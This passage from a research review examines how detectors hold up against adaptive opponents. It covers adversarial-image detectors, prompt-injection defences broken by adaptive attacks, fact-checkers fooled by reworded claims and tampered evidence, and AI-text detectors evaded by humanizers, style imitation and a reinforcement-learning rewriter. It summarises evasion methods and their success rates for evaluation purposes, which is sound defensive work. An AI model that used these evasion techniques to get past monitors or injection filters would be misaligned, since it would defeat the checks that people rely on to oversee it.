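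None of the ten detectors withstood the fully informed opponent. One had caught 98.5% of the unaware opponent's altered digits, but the informed opponent evaded it every time. The average distortion, a measure of how much the picture has to change, rose only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. Hiding the detector's parameters would not have helped much, because the partly informed opponent still succeeded 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than it needed without a detector.

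One of the detectors relied on a trace like those in the last section. It worked on pictures of handwritten digits because their edge pixels are almost always blank, and the usual methods of altering a picture change those pixels. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between original and altered colour photographs, and the detector did not work on them.

The strongest of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flagged pictures for which the answers varied. It caught 60% of the pictures altered by Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They worked out why the attack had failed, revised it, and succeeded 98% of the time. On colour photographs, evading this detector took about five times as much distortion as fooling an unprotected classifier, but the changes were still too small to see. If they had stopped after the first attack, they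 would have concluded that the detector catches 60% of pictures altered by an informed opponent.

Athalye and colleagues found that such failed searches were common. An attacker usually searches by following the gradient, a calculation of how each small change to a picture would affect the result. Some defences make the gradient useless, whether or not their designers intend it. The search then fails even though pictures that would defeat the defence still exist, and another kind of search can find them. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on this effect. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of them completely and one partly. The other two defences trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and their developers' claims held up. The stronger of the two defences classified 47% of altered pictures correctly.

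A failed search for an attack and a robust defence look the same in the results, so testers need a way to distinguish them. Athalye and colleagues suggest several checks. An opponent who knows more should do at least as well as one who knows less. An opponent who may make larger changes should succeed more often, and one who may make unlimited changes should always succeed. If the results don't follow this pattern, the attack probably needs more work.

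### When developers attack their own defences

Developers took up this advice quickly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that included an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To see whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr's team attacked thirteen recent defences and got past all of them, at least partly. The developers of almost all thirteen had already run their own adaptive tests. Twelve of the thirteen development teams replied and confirmed the results.

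Two of the defences show how much the outcomes varied:

| Defence | Developers' result | Result of Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Detector that adds noise to a picture and checks whether the classifier's scores shift | 71% of altered pictures caught | 0% caught |
| Separate detector for each kind of object, checking an ordinary classifier | 30% handled correctly | 11% handled correctly |
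| The same detectors, used as the classifier | 55% handled correctly | 37% handled correctly |

The last two rows show two versions of one defence, with the false-positive rate set at 5%. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had done nearly everything right. When Tramèr's team doubled the length of their search and restarted it ten times, the results fell by only about one more percentage point, so 11% and 37% are probably close to the true figures. The defence was weaker than its developers believed, but it still partly worked against an informed opponent.

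The developers' tests fell short for several reasons. Some reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some stopped searching for a successful attack too early, or directed the search at a goal that did not quite match evasion. Automated tools do not remove the need to adapt attacks to each defence. One leading tool had been run on four of the same defences, and it only partly succeeded on two that Tramèr and colleagues beat completely.

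The thirteen defences are not a random sample, because Tramèr and colleagues picked ones that illustrated different ideas. But they reported on every defence they picked, so they did not select for failures. The study qualifies the earlier advice, because developers who report that their detector survived an adaptive attack may simply not have found the right attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that people who have spent months building a defence easily come to believe in it, and must then try as hard as they can to prove themselves wrong.

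The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that small changes to an attack could defeat many defences that had done well on a fixed test set.

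A more recent result is better for the defender. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a detector for instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads. The basic version clearly did worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. The developers then trained it on attacks that a language model had paraphrased. The retrained detector brought the success rate of adaptive attacks below 10% on the harder of two test sets, but it made the agent somewhat less useful. The training did not include the adaptive attacks, which were much stronger than the paraphrases. This is good evidence that training on weak attacks can sometimes protect against stronger ones, though the developers ran the test themselves and an outside group might find a better attack.

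### When evasion costs the opponent the effect

A detector can be useful without flagging every attempt if an opponent can get past it only by giving up what the manipulation was for. For example, if a citation checker compares every field with a complete database, a forger can pass only by citing a real work, so the reference is no longer fabricated.

The inpainting detectors that Nebioglu and colleagues tested offered no such protection, because an evader could remove the autoencoder's trace and keep the generated content in the picture. Similarly, the fivefold increase in distortion in Carlini and Wagner's study does little to hinder an opponent if people still can't see the change.

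To measure this kind of success, a tester can look for the largest effect that an opponent achieves without triggering the detector:

undetected effect = the largest effect(a) over attacks a that score below the threshold

Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, measured a trade-off of this type in robots that use a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show over the next few moments. A planner or safety check may act on the prediction before the real outcome is known. The opponent knows the world model fully and tries to corrupt its prediction. To do this, the opponent can change each pixel of the current camera picture by a limited amount. Corruption is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the corrupted and normal predictions, so 0 means they match. The detector uses the world model itself to measure how unnatural a prediction looks.

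Chen and colleagues first let the opponent ignore the detector, then made it give more and more weight to evasion.

| Weight on evasion | Corruption | Share of original corruption | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 86% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 56% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 23% | 0.06 |

As evasion improved, corruption fell from 0.279 to 0.064. These figures show a trade-off, but they don't quite support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the opponent cannot evade the detector and corrupt the prediction at the same time. The detector's AUROC had already fallen to 0.31 when more than half of the corruption remained. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector usually rates corrupted predictions as more natural than normal ones.

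The remaining corruption matters only if it is enough to do harm. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used a check that rejects a prediction when its corruption passes a cut-off, which they set at 0.1 in one case and 0.2 in another. The 0.156 in the table falls between the two, so whether the opponent at that setting counts as successful depends on the cut-off.

Corruption is also only a stand-in for harm. When the same world model controlled a robot directly, corrupting its predictions lowered the robot's success rate only from 97.8% to 96.6%, because new camera pictures kept correcting its errors. Chen and colleagues did cause serious failures in a robot that used a different world model's predictions to choose between possible actions. Its success rate fell from 55% to 5% in 20 runs of one task. But they did not test whether an opponent could evade the detector and still make this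 robot fail.

They also ran the evasion test themselves, on four tasks with four weights. A more skilled opponent might keep more of the corruption at the same level of detection, as happened with most of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues retested.

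## Fact-checkers on inserted errors and on real ones

Researchers have tested fact-checkers on planted, natural and adaptive cases, though rarely on all three in one study. The tests cover two tasks. In a consistency check, the detector gets a text and its source, such as a summary and the article it summarises, and looks for anything the source does not support. In a claim check, the detector gets a statement and decides whether it is true, using evidence it looks up or knowledge it already has.

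Checking a summary against its source article and checking it against the facts can give different results. A summary that adds a politician's correct age fails the consistency check if the article never gives the age. A summary that repeats a mistake from the article passes that check. Neither check tests whether the writer knew the text was false, which is what a lie detector has to determine.

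### How a script inserts an error

Many planted errors in this field come from a method that Kryściński and colleagues published in 2020 with FactCC, a consistency checker and its data. Their script takes a sentence that the article supports and replaces a name or number with another of the same kind. It can also insert a "not". It then labels the altered sentence as an error. To get more correct examples, it translates sentences into another language and back, which changes the wording but should keep the meaning.

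| Edit | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | The museum bought 12 paintings from Anna Visser. | Correct |
| Entity swap | The museum bought 12 paintings from Tom Bakker. | Error |
| Number swap | The museum bought 40 paintings from Anna Visser. | Error |
| Negation | The museum did not buy 12 paintings from Anna Visser. | Error |
| Paraphrase | Anna Visser sold the museum 12 paintings. | Correct |

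### Inserted errors and the errors summarisers make

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) compared these edits with the mistakes that summarising models made on two news collections. Summaries in the CNN/Daily Mail collection stay close to the article's wording. Those in XSum, which uses BBC articles, are single sentences that combine information from different parts of the article.

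Summarisers made different mistakes on the two collections. On XSum, 60% of the errors made by BART, a leading summariser at the time, added information that was not in the article, and the other 40% misread or wrongly combined the article's content. On CNN/Daily Mail, only 14% of summaries had an error, and most of those errors garbled an event when the model shortened or merged sentences. One summary, for instance, put two boys in critical condition in the US Virgin Islands, when they were in hospital after a trip there. The scripted edits produced almost no errors of this kind except by swapping pronouns.

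Goyal and Durrett then trained detectors on planted errors and tested them on new planted errors and on real ones. They created the planted errors with scripted edits and by taking the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, which is more likely to contain a mistake than the best one. The table gives results for DAE, a detector that judges each grammatical link between words separately. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct summaries passed, so guessing scores 50%.

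| Collection | Planted errors used in training | New planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | Scripted edits | 95% | 77% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Paraphrases | 97% | 72% |
| XSum | Scripted edits | 94% | 51% |
| XSum | Paraphrases | 97% | 53% |

On XSum, the detector was almost perfect on planted errors but close to guessing on real ones. During training on the CNN/Daily Mail data, accuracy on new planted errors rose steadily, while accuracy on real errors went up and down. A developer who picked the version with the best score on planted errors could easily have picked one that did poorly on real errors.

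Training on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the natural errors raised DAE's accuracy on XSum to 79%. But no detector trained on those summaries scored above 56% on CNN/Daily Mail, where training on errors planted by script in CNN/Daily Mail text had given 77%. Within XSum, detectors trained without a particular summariser's errors scored between 74% and 85% on them, about the same as detectors trained with them.

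These models were small by later standards. The labels are also inexact, since the two researchers agreed on which words were wrong only 74% of the time.

### Rankings that changed on harder data

*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that planted tests can show even which detector is best, because detectors may lose different amounts on real errors. It compares three small specialised detectors with language models on 150 sentences from the synthetic part of FactCC, then on three harder sets. AggreFact contains real machine summaries of news, and DialSummEval contains summaries of conversations. SummEdits contains summaries that a language model edited, in ten fields from legal bills to Shakespeare, and people checked whether each edit introduced an error.

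| Detector | FactCC | AggreFact | DialSummEval | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 97% | 72% | 63% | 59% |
| QAFactEval | 94% | 74% | 64% | 66% |
| DAE | 67% | 76% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4 | 91% | 74% | 68% | 82% |

Two of the four specialised detectors beat every language model on FactCC, but Laban and colleagues suspected that they had overfitted to a simple task. SummaC, the best of the four on FactCC, was the worst on AggreFact, and DAE went from worst to best. The detectors' AggreFact scores are only a few points apart, so their exact order there means little, but a buyer who relied on FactCC would have rejected DAE without good reason.

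SummEdits also uses planted errors, and it was much harder than FactCC for the specialised detectors. People scored about 91% on it. Average accuracy across all the detectors was 70% on inserted negations and 61% on changed names and phrases. It was 74% on summaries with four types of error and 59% on those with one. A planted test can therefore be hard if its makers choose subtle edits and put few of them in each text.

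Some of the loss on natural summaries comes from bad labels. Laban and colleagues looked at 101 AggreFact summaries that GPT-4 had flagged but the data set listed as correct. In 80 of them, GPT-4 had found a real error that the original annotators had missed. At least 6% of the labels in the set are therefore wrong, which is too few to explain a fall of 20 points or more.

Published scores on natural summaries can also be too high. Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, found that earlier studies had set each detector's threshold on part of the same data set they tested it on. The best threshold differed widely between data sets, even when all the summaries came from recent models. When Chandler and colleagues set the thresholds on other data sets, as a user with no labelled data would have to, accuracy fell substantially for the five detectors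 they tried.

### Errors that a newspaper had to correct

Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), all of the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei, tested planted errors under more favourable conditions in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, because they designed the errors to resemble natural ones. They first sorted the mistakes in 234 corrections that the newspaper had published between 2020 and 2023. Wrong names were the most common type, with 57 cases. Other types included wrong figures, wrong dates, amounts out by a factor of ten or more, and names written with the wrong characters for the right sound.

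They then wrote a script for each of seven common types of error and applied the scripts to articles from December 2020. To plant a wrong name, the script hid the real one, had a language model suggest replacements, and kept those of the same kind, such as another company for a company. To plant a wrong year, the script picked a year within five years of the original. It changed every occurrence of the word so that the article would not contradict itself. The test had 1,100 altered texts and 100 unaltered ones.

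The test on real errors used the same 234 corrections. The researchers kept the 147 errors that were in the text rather than in a chart or table and could be fixed by replacing a word or number. This makes the comparison fairer than most, since it leaves out real errors whose form the scripts could not have imitated.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to find the errors without looking anything up, after seeing six worked examples. The score is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

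F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Task | F1 on planted errors | F1 on real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the sentences with an error | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Mark the wrong words | 52.0% | 16.9% |

On planted errors, 79% of the words GPT-5.4 marked as errors were wrong, and it found 39% of the wrong words. The paper reports only F1 for real errors, so it is unclear whether the model missed more of them or raised more false alarms.

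### Missing knowledge or misleading planting?

Iwamoto and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the background knowledge needed to catch real errors. Their analysis of the planted errors, which they sorted by what a reader would need to notice them, gives this some support. Some clash with the rest of the article, such as a chain of shops that "decreased" from 306 to 693. Others need outside knowledge, such as the name of the US president whose private banker had just resigned. GPT-5.4 did best on errors detectable from context and much worse on those that needed outside knowledge.

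But the model had no access to sources in either test, so missing knowledge can explain the gap only if catching real errors requires it more often, or requires more obscure knowledge. This is likely, because every real error in the test had already got past the newspaper's editors. Editors would have caught many of the errors that contradict the rest of the article, so a careful reader probably cannot spot the published ones without checking sources. For example, one correction changed a company's capital from 30 million yen to 35 million. The rest of the article is unlikely to reveal that mistake, and a model would need a company register to be sure of it.

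A different mix of error types cannot explain the gap by itself. On a second planted set, built from the open news site Wikinews, GPT-5.4's word-level F1 across seven error types ranged from 34% for wrong dates to 70% for amounts with the wrong number of digits. The F1 of a pooled set lies between the lowest and highest F1 of its parts, so no mix of those types could bring it down to 17%. The scripts did not plant wrong synonyms or a few miscellaneous word errors, but these make up at most 27 of the 147 real cases. Most of the gap therefore probably arises because real errors are harder to catch than planted errors of the same type, and reweighting by the mixture formula cannot remove that difference.

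Only 75 of the planted errors could be detected from odd grammar or from the replacement word alone, so traces left by planting them seem to matter little in this case.

Missing knowledge is a plausible explanation for much of the gap, but the study does not establish how much. The researchers graded only the planted errors by difficulty, so nobody can compare real and planted errors that need the same amount of knowledge. If the gap closed when both tests were rerun with a search tool, missing knowledge would be the main cause. If the gap remained, something else about the planted errors would be making them easy to catch. Either way, the planted-error score poorly predicted how GPT-5.4 would do as a newspaper's fact-checker under the tested conditions.

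### Claims written to defeat a checker

Research on adaptive manipulation has concentrated on claim checking, and much of it uses FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims. People wrote these claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia, so even the ordinary false ones are planted. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes how checkers learned to associate wording in these claims, such as "did not", with a particular verdict. When researchers wrote new pairs of claims and evidence without such patterns, accuracy fell by more than 20 points, to below 60%.

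The organisers of FEVER held a contest in which some teams built checkers, others wrote claims to defeat them, and the builders could then repair their checkers. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, report the results for eight checkers. The attacking teams could submit 50 trial claims twice a day and see how every checker scored, so their claims were adaptive. The organisers also ran a fixed script that altered claims by rule. A checker got credit only if it gave the right verdict and found the right evidence.

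The paper reports each attack's strength as the share of its claims that were valid multiplied by the checkers' average failure rate. Dividing by the first number gives the average score of the eight checkers on each set of claims:

| Claims | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary FEVER test | 58% |
| Fixed script | 40% |
| Three attacking teams | 20%, 21% and 32% |

Results from the script showed some weakness in the checkers but underestimated how well people with feedback could fool them. Choosing a checker by its score on ordinary claims would also have been a mistake. DOMLIN scored highest on ordinary claims but fell from 68% to 36% on the combined attacks, while Papelo, seventh of the eight on ordinary claims, scored highest on the attacks with 37%.

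Only one team submitted a repaired checker. Its score on the attacks rose from 33% to 37%, and its ordinary score also rose slightly. The contest then ended, so nobody tried new attacks on the repaired version, although Athalye and colleagues recommend doing so after any change to a defence.

The effect of feedback is clearer in a newer study. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword each claim in 15 ways and gave three checkers the correct evidence. On FEVER claims, older fixed edits such as typos and synonyms lowered the checkers' accuracy by at most 10 points, and a randomly chosen rewording lowered it by up to 18. When the attacker could query the checker and pick the most damaging of the 15 rewordings for each claim, accuracy fell to between 13% and 16%.

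That last figure probably makes the checkers look weaker than they are. Leite and colleagues kept a style of rewording if people reading the evidence still reached the original verdict on more than 80% of a sample. In the styles they kept, fewer than 1.5% of rewordings made a true claim false or a false claim true, but others may have made the claim too vague to judge. An opponent who always picks the most damaging version will tend to pick the vague ones, and a false claim too vague to check may also be too vague to mislead anyone. Still, vague rewordings probably don't explain most of such a large fall.

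Web access does not remove the problem. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models that search for evidence before giving a verdict. Reworded claims lowered the models' accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%, even though the attacker could not see their internal workings and practised on a substitute.

### Tampered evidence and what remains untested

An opponent can also tamper with the documents that a checker consults rather than the claim itself. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, added false passages to the evidence used to train a checker and tested filters meant to remove them. One filter, RAGDefender, caught only 27% to 38% of these passages, although its developers had reported a detection rate of 94% on earlier ones. The earlier passages were often garbled because a program had optimised them to appear in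 search results, while a language model had written the new ones in fluent prose.

This large loss came from a change in the type of false passage, not from an opponent studying the filter. The replacement filter that Qazi and colleagues propose caught 70% to 86% of the passages, but nobody had written them to get past it, so its performance against an adaptive opponent is also unknown.

Many defences have not been tested even on known attacks. Liu and colleagues counted 53 published attacks on fact-checkers and found defences against only 13 of them. They also found no common benchmark, and few tests of language-model checkers that went beyond hand-designed changes to claims. Some newer work still relies on scripts. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) deletes, replaces or distorts sentences in the evidence. Its stated aim is to imitate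 realistic degradation rather than an attack.

The evidence is most limited for consistency checks. Goyal and Durrett, Laban and colleagues, and Chandler and colleagues all tested detectors on errors that nobody had shaped to evade them, so their results don't show how well a checker would perform if a company trained the summariser on the checker's score. The attacks on claim checks come from researchers and contest teams. Leite and colleagues took their styles of rewording from real disinformation, but did not collect false claims that propagandists had revised after a checker caught them.

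## AI-text detectors on scripted edits, humanizers and new models

Few opponents are known to revise a claim after a fact-checker has caught it, but companies sell programs, called humanizers, that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. New language models also come out every few months, and their prose can differ from that of older models even when no one is trying to evade detection.

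Natural cases are hard to use for testing AI-text detectors because nobody can be sure whether a person or an AI wrote a text found online or in a pile of essays. Testers therefore generate most of the AI text themselves and usually take human text from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What the two kinds of detector read

Likelihood-based detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. The simplest one averages the log probability of the words:

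log-likelihood score = [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + … + log p(wₙ)] / n

Here p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to the i-th word given the words before it. Machine text tends to score high, but people also write predictable text, especially on familiar subjects, so newer detectors compare the score with a baseline. Fast-DetectGPT estimates how far the probability would fall if some of the words changed, and the fall is usually larger for machine text. Binoculars measures how improbable the text is under one model, then divides that by how improbable a second model's predictions are under the same model. An unusual subject raises both numbers, so it affects the ratio less. These detectors work without examples of AI writing, but each needs a threshold.

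Trained classifiers can use any pattern of wording or style that separates human from machine texts. RADAR, one such classifier, was trained against a paraphrasing program. Pangram, a commercial detector that universities and conferences use, is another. GPTZero, also a commercial product, relies on how surprising the words are and how much that surprise varies through the text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends.

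The two kinds of detector react differently to the same edit. Shill and Nandi used a script to replace about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, then measured how many machine-written texts each detector still caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Kind | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Likelihood | 74% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Likelihood | 69% | 22% |
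| RADAR | Classifier | 24% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | Classifier | 23% | 17% |

After the synonym edit, the likelihood-based detectors caught fewer than half as many AI texts as before, because the synonyms were less probable than the words they replaced. The classifiers lost less, but they had caught few texts to begin with. Binoculars, a likelihood-based detector, caught more after the edit than RADAR, a classifier, did before it.

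### The same edits on human and machine text

RAID (Dugan et al., 2024) is the field's standard set of scripted edits. It contains human and machine texts in several genres and applies eleven edits to each, including misspellings, swapped numbers, extra spaces, synonyms and a full paraphrase.

Testers have usually edited only the machine text and compared it with untouched human writing. That leaves out innocent people who use a grammar checker, a translator or a paraphraser. Shill and Nandi therefore edited both sides. They ran nine detectors on samples from RAID and from a second collection, DetectRL, each with 1,440 human and 720 machine documents, and calculated two versions of the AUROC. With S for the detector's score:

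one-sided AUROC = chance that S(edited machine text) > S(unedited human text)

two-sided AUROC = chance that S(edited machine text) > S(edited human text)

They also kept the threshold that flags 1% of unedited human documents and counted how many edited human documents passed it. Some results from RAID:

| Edit | Detector | AUROC without edits | One-sided | Two-sided | Edited human texts flagged |
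|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Invisible characters | Log-likelihood | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Invisible characters | Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Synonyms | Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0% |
| Misspellings | Binoculars | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0% |

Paraphrasing raised Binoculars' AUROC only when it was applied to one side of the comparison. When both the human and AI texts were paraphrased, the AUROC fell below its starting value and the detector flagged one in seven human documents.

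The one-sided figure can mislead, as it does for invisible characters, which take up no space on the page. Inserting them raised machine scores by 1.4 units and human scores by 2.3, where one unit is the average gap between the two before editing. The gap therefore shrank from 1 unit to 1 + 1.4 − 2.3 = 0.1. A one-sided test compares the raised machine scores with scores for unedited human text, so the detector seems to have improved.

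The one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations of detector and edit across both collections, and 31 of those rises were statistically significant. The two-sided AUROC fell significantly in 93 combinations and rose significantly in none. False accusations were worst on DetectRL, where two of the simpler likelihood-based detectors flagged all 1,440 human documents that contained invisible characters. A stronger detector, Fast-DetectGPT with the pair of language models its developers recommend, flagged 99.9% of such human documents in RAID, compared with 2% for Fast-DetectGPT with an older and weaker model.

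These extreme figures overstate the danger to ordinary writers. Few people fill an essay with invisible characters, and removing them with a simple cleaning step brought the log-likelihood detector's FPR back from 98.5% to 1%. Misspellings, missing articles, odd spacing and similar slips left the FPR at 2% or less for all nine detectors. Edits that people really make with software gave more worrying results. One version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20% of human documents after paraphrasing. On DetectRL, RADAR flagged 37% of human text that had been translated into another language and back, while the one-sided AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956.

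The two-sided AUROC fits edits that innocent writers make as often as evaders do. For an edit that only evaders make, the one-sided AUROC is the realistic measure, and the two-sided figure can overstate the detector's performance. In the synonym row, for example, Binoculars' two-sided AUROC is 0.80, but if honest writers never run such a script, the one-sided figure of 0.67 applies.

Text length can affect detection as much as any edit. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words and kept the threshold for full-length text, RADAR flagged 61% of the human-written ones. Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate stayed at 1%, but its true positive rate fell from 72% to 32%.

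### Why an old paraphraser no longer stands for evasion

RAID's paraphrases come from DIPPER, a program that Krishna and colleagues released in 2023. It defeated most detectors of the time, and many later studies have used it to test evasion. Shill and Nandi found that the one-sided AUROC rose after paraphrasing for five of nine detectors. They attribute this to DIPPER masking the original model's patterns with its own, which also look like machine writing. A high score on DIPPER paraphrases may therefore show only that a detector recognises one program's output.

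The paper's claim that paraphrasing no longer evades most detectors is slightly overstated, because all nine caught fewer machine texts at the 1% threshold after DIPPER paraphrased them. Binoculars' detection rate fell by only six points, but that of Lastde, another likelihood-based detector, fell from 41% to 18%. DIPPER is also a poor substitute for an adaptive adversary, because it paraphrases without any information about the detector.

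In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to rewrite text so that it gets low detector scores but keeps its meaning. They ran the model once on each of 14,656 machine texts. At a 1% false positive rate, four open detectors caught an average of 2.4% of the rewritten texts.

| Detector | Used in training the rewriter | Rewritten texts caught |
|---|---|---|
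| RoBERTa | Yes | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Yes | 0.2% |
| Binoculars | No | 0.2% |
| MAGE | No | 8.9% |

Two of the detectors failed even though they played no part in the training, so keeping a detector secret would probably not have protected it. The study is limited as evidence about detectors in general because the four averaged an AUROC of only 0.79 on unaltered machine text, and Ranganath and Ramesh tested no commercial detectors. Binoculars also ran on smaller and older language models than in Shill and Nandi's test, so its 0.2% cannot be compared directly with the 68% it caught after DIPPER.

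### Commercial humanizers

Commercial detectors have done much better than open ones in most comparisons, and at first one of them also caught nearly all text that had been run through a humanizer. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four language models write matching passages. They then ran every AI passage through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Pangram missed at most 5% of the humanized passages in any combination of genre and model, and none of those from novels or résumés. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, missed 2% to 21%. GPTZero missed 26% to 77%, and more than half in most combinations, compared with at most 7% before humanizing.

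A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They collected 642 abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write three versions of each, some by polishing the original abstract and others from the article alone. Pangram missed 14% to 19% of these versions and GPTZero missed 38% to 44%. After the researchers ran the versions through a humanizer called Undetectable AI, both detectors missed at least 96%.

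The two studies differ in the humanizer, the kind of text, the language models and the detector versions, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Jabarian and Imas also fitted each detector's threshold to their own test passages, separately for each genre, while Karr and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5.

Not all humanizers succeeded in a third test. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, analysed a public leaderboard from October 2026, for which 33 AI texts were run through 11 humanizers and then seven commercial detectors. The average "human" score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.13 for Undetectable AI to 0.96 for the most successful humanizer. Undetectable AI had beaten both detectors in the test by Karr and colleagues. Detector companies may have retrained on its output since then, or it may work better on abstracts than on the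 leaderboard's essays, emails and blog posts. Under either explanation, one month's result for a humanizer would be a weak guide to the next month's.

Pangram says its detector held up in tests on 19 humanizers and paraphrasers. It also says the detector is more likely to catch a humanizer's output the more fluent that output is. If so, users who want to evade the detector have to accept less fluent text. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but there is independent evidence that humanizing damages texts. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived in the 20 leaderboard texts that contained any. Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the texts. Many of the changes were harmless rewordings of sample phrases in quotation marks. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%, and WriteHuman, the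 tool that evaded detectors best, had the highest rate.

One humanized passage that Jabarian and Imas reprint is about a training bill that failed in the North Dakota Senate. It gives "a recent court loss" as the cause, but the AI passage it started from includes no such loss. An error like this could ruin a news story but might not bother a student who only needs a plausible essay. Across the 11 tools, evading detectors was not reliably linked to changing details (correlation −0.46, 95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08), so a buyer might find a tool that evades detectors and keeps the details intact.

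A journalist at Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found weaknesses in Pangram by hand during preliminary tests, then built 588 AI samples to exploit them. Pangram labelled 86% of the samples as human. Because the samples targeted known weaknesses, that rate is a poor estimate of how often Pangram misses ordinary AI text. The journalist was fairly impressed by how well the detector resisted other attempts.

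### AI text that imitates an author

An opponent can reduce detection without a humanizer. Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai as available in June 2026. The human sample was 495 passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 297 passages in two ways. In the first, the model received five passages by one of the human authors and wrote a new piece in the same style. In the second, it received only a short prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a story about a lost dog.

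| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Style-imitating AI passages missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Scientific passages among these missed | 25 of 99 (25%) | 24 of 99 (24%) | 29 of 99 (29%) |

The result for plain AI text agrees with *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the web pages that AI search engines cite. In that study, Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts from RAID or on plain text from recent models. These tests alone could give a buyer too much confidence in the detectors, because they don't include AI text altered to avoid detection.

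The imitation prompts did not mention detectors, and nobody adjusted the passages after seeing a score. The passages are planted cases, but people also ask chatbots to imitate their writing for ordinary reasons, such as matching the tone of their earlier work. The misses were concentrated in science. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Gemini wrote, but only one of the 99 fiction passages from all three models.

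Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return the verdict "mixed", which Epoch AI counted as a miss because the model had written the whole passage. Counting "mixed" as a catch lowers Pangram's miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. A university that investigates every "mixed" verdict would catch more of these texts, but it would also investigate more people who had written most of the text themselves.

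### New language models

Detectors can lose accuracy even when no one is trying to evade them. For eight of the nine detectors in Shill and Nandi's study, which model wrote the text affected accuracy more than any edit did. Binoculars had a perfect AUROC of 1 on text from ChatGPT, but 0.43, worse than guessing, on text from one setting of an older model, MPT.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tracked this effect across 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. Each version rewrote 4,000 abstracts that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* had published between 2009 and 2018, first reducing each abstract to its key points and then expanding these into a new one. Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on the rewrites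 and set every threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

Classifiers trained on rewrites by the same model version they were tested on caught a median of 99.9% of them. The more realistic test used classifiers trained only on earlier versions from the same company, because a new model's text reaches a journal before anyone can train on it. These classifiers still caught at least 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions with a predecessor, but only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026.

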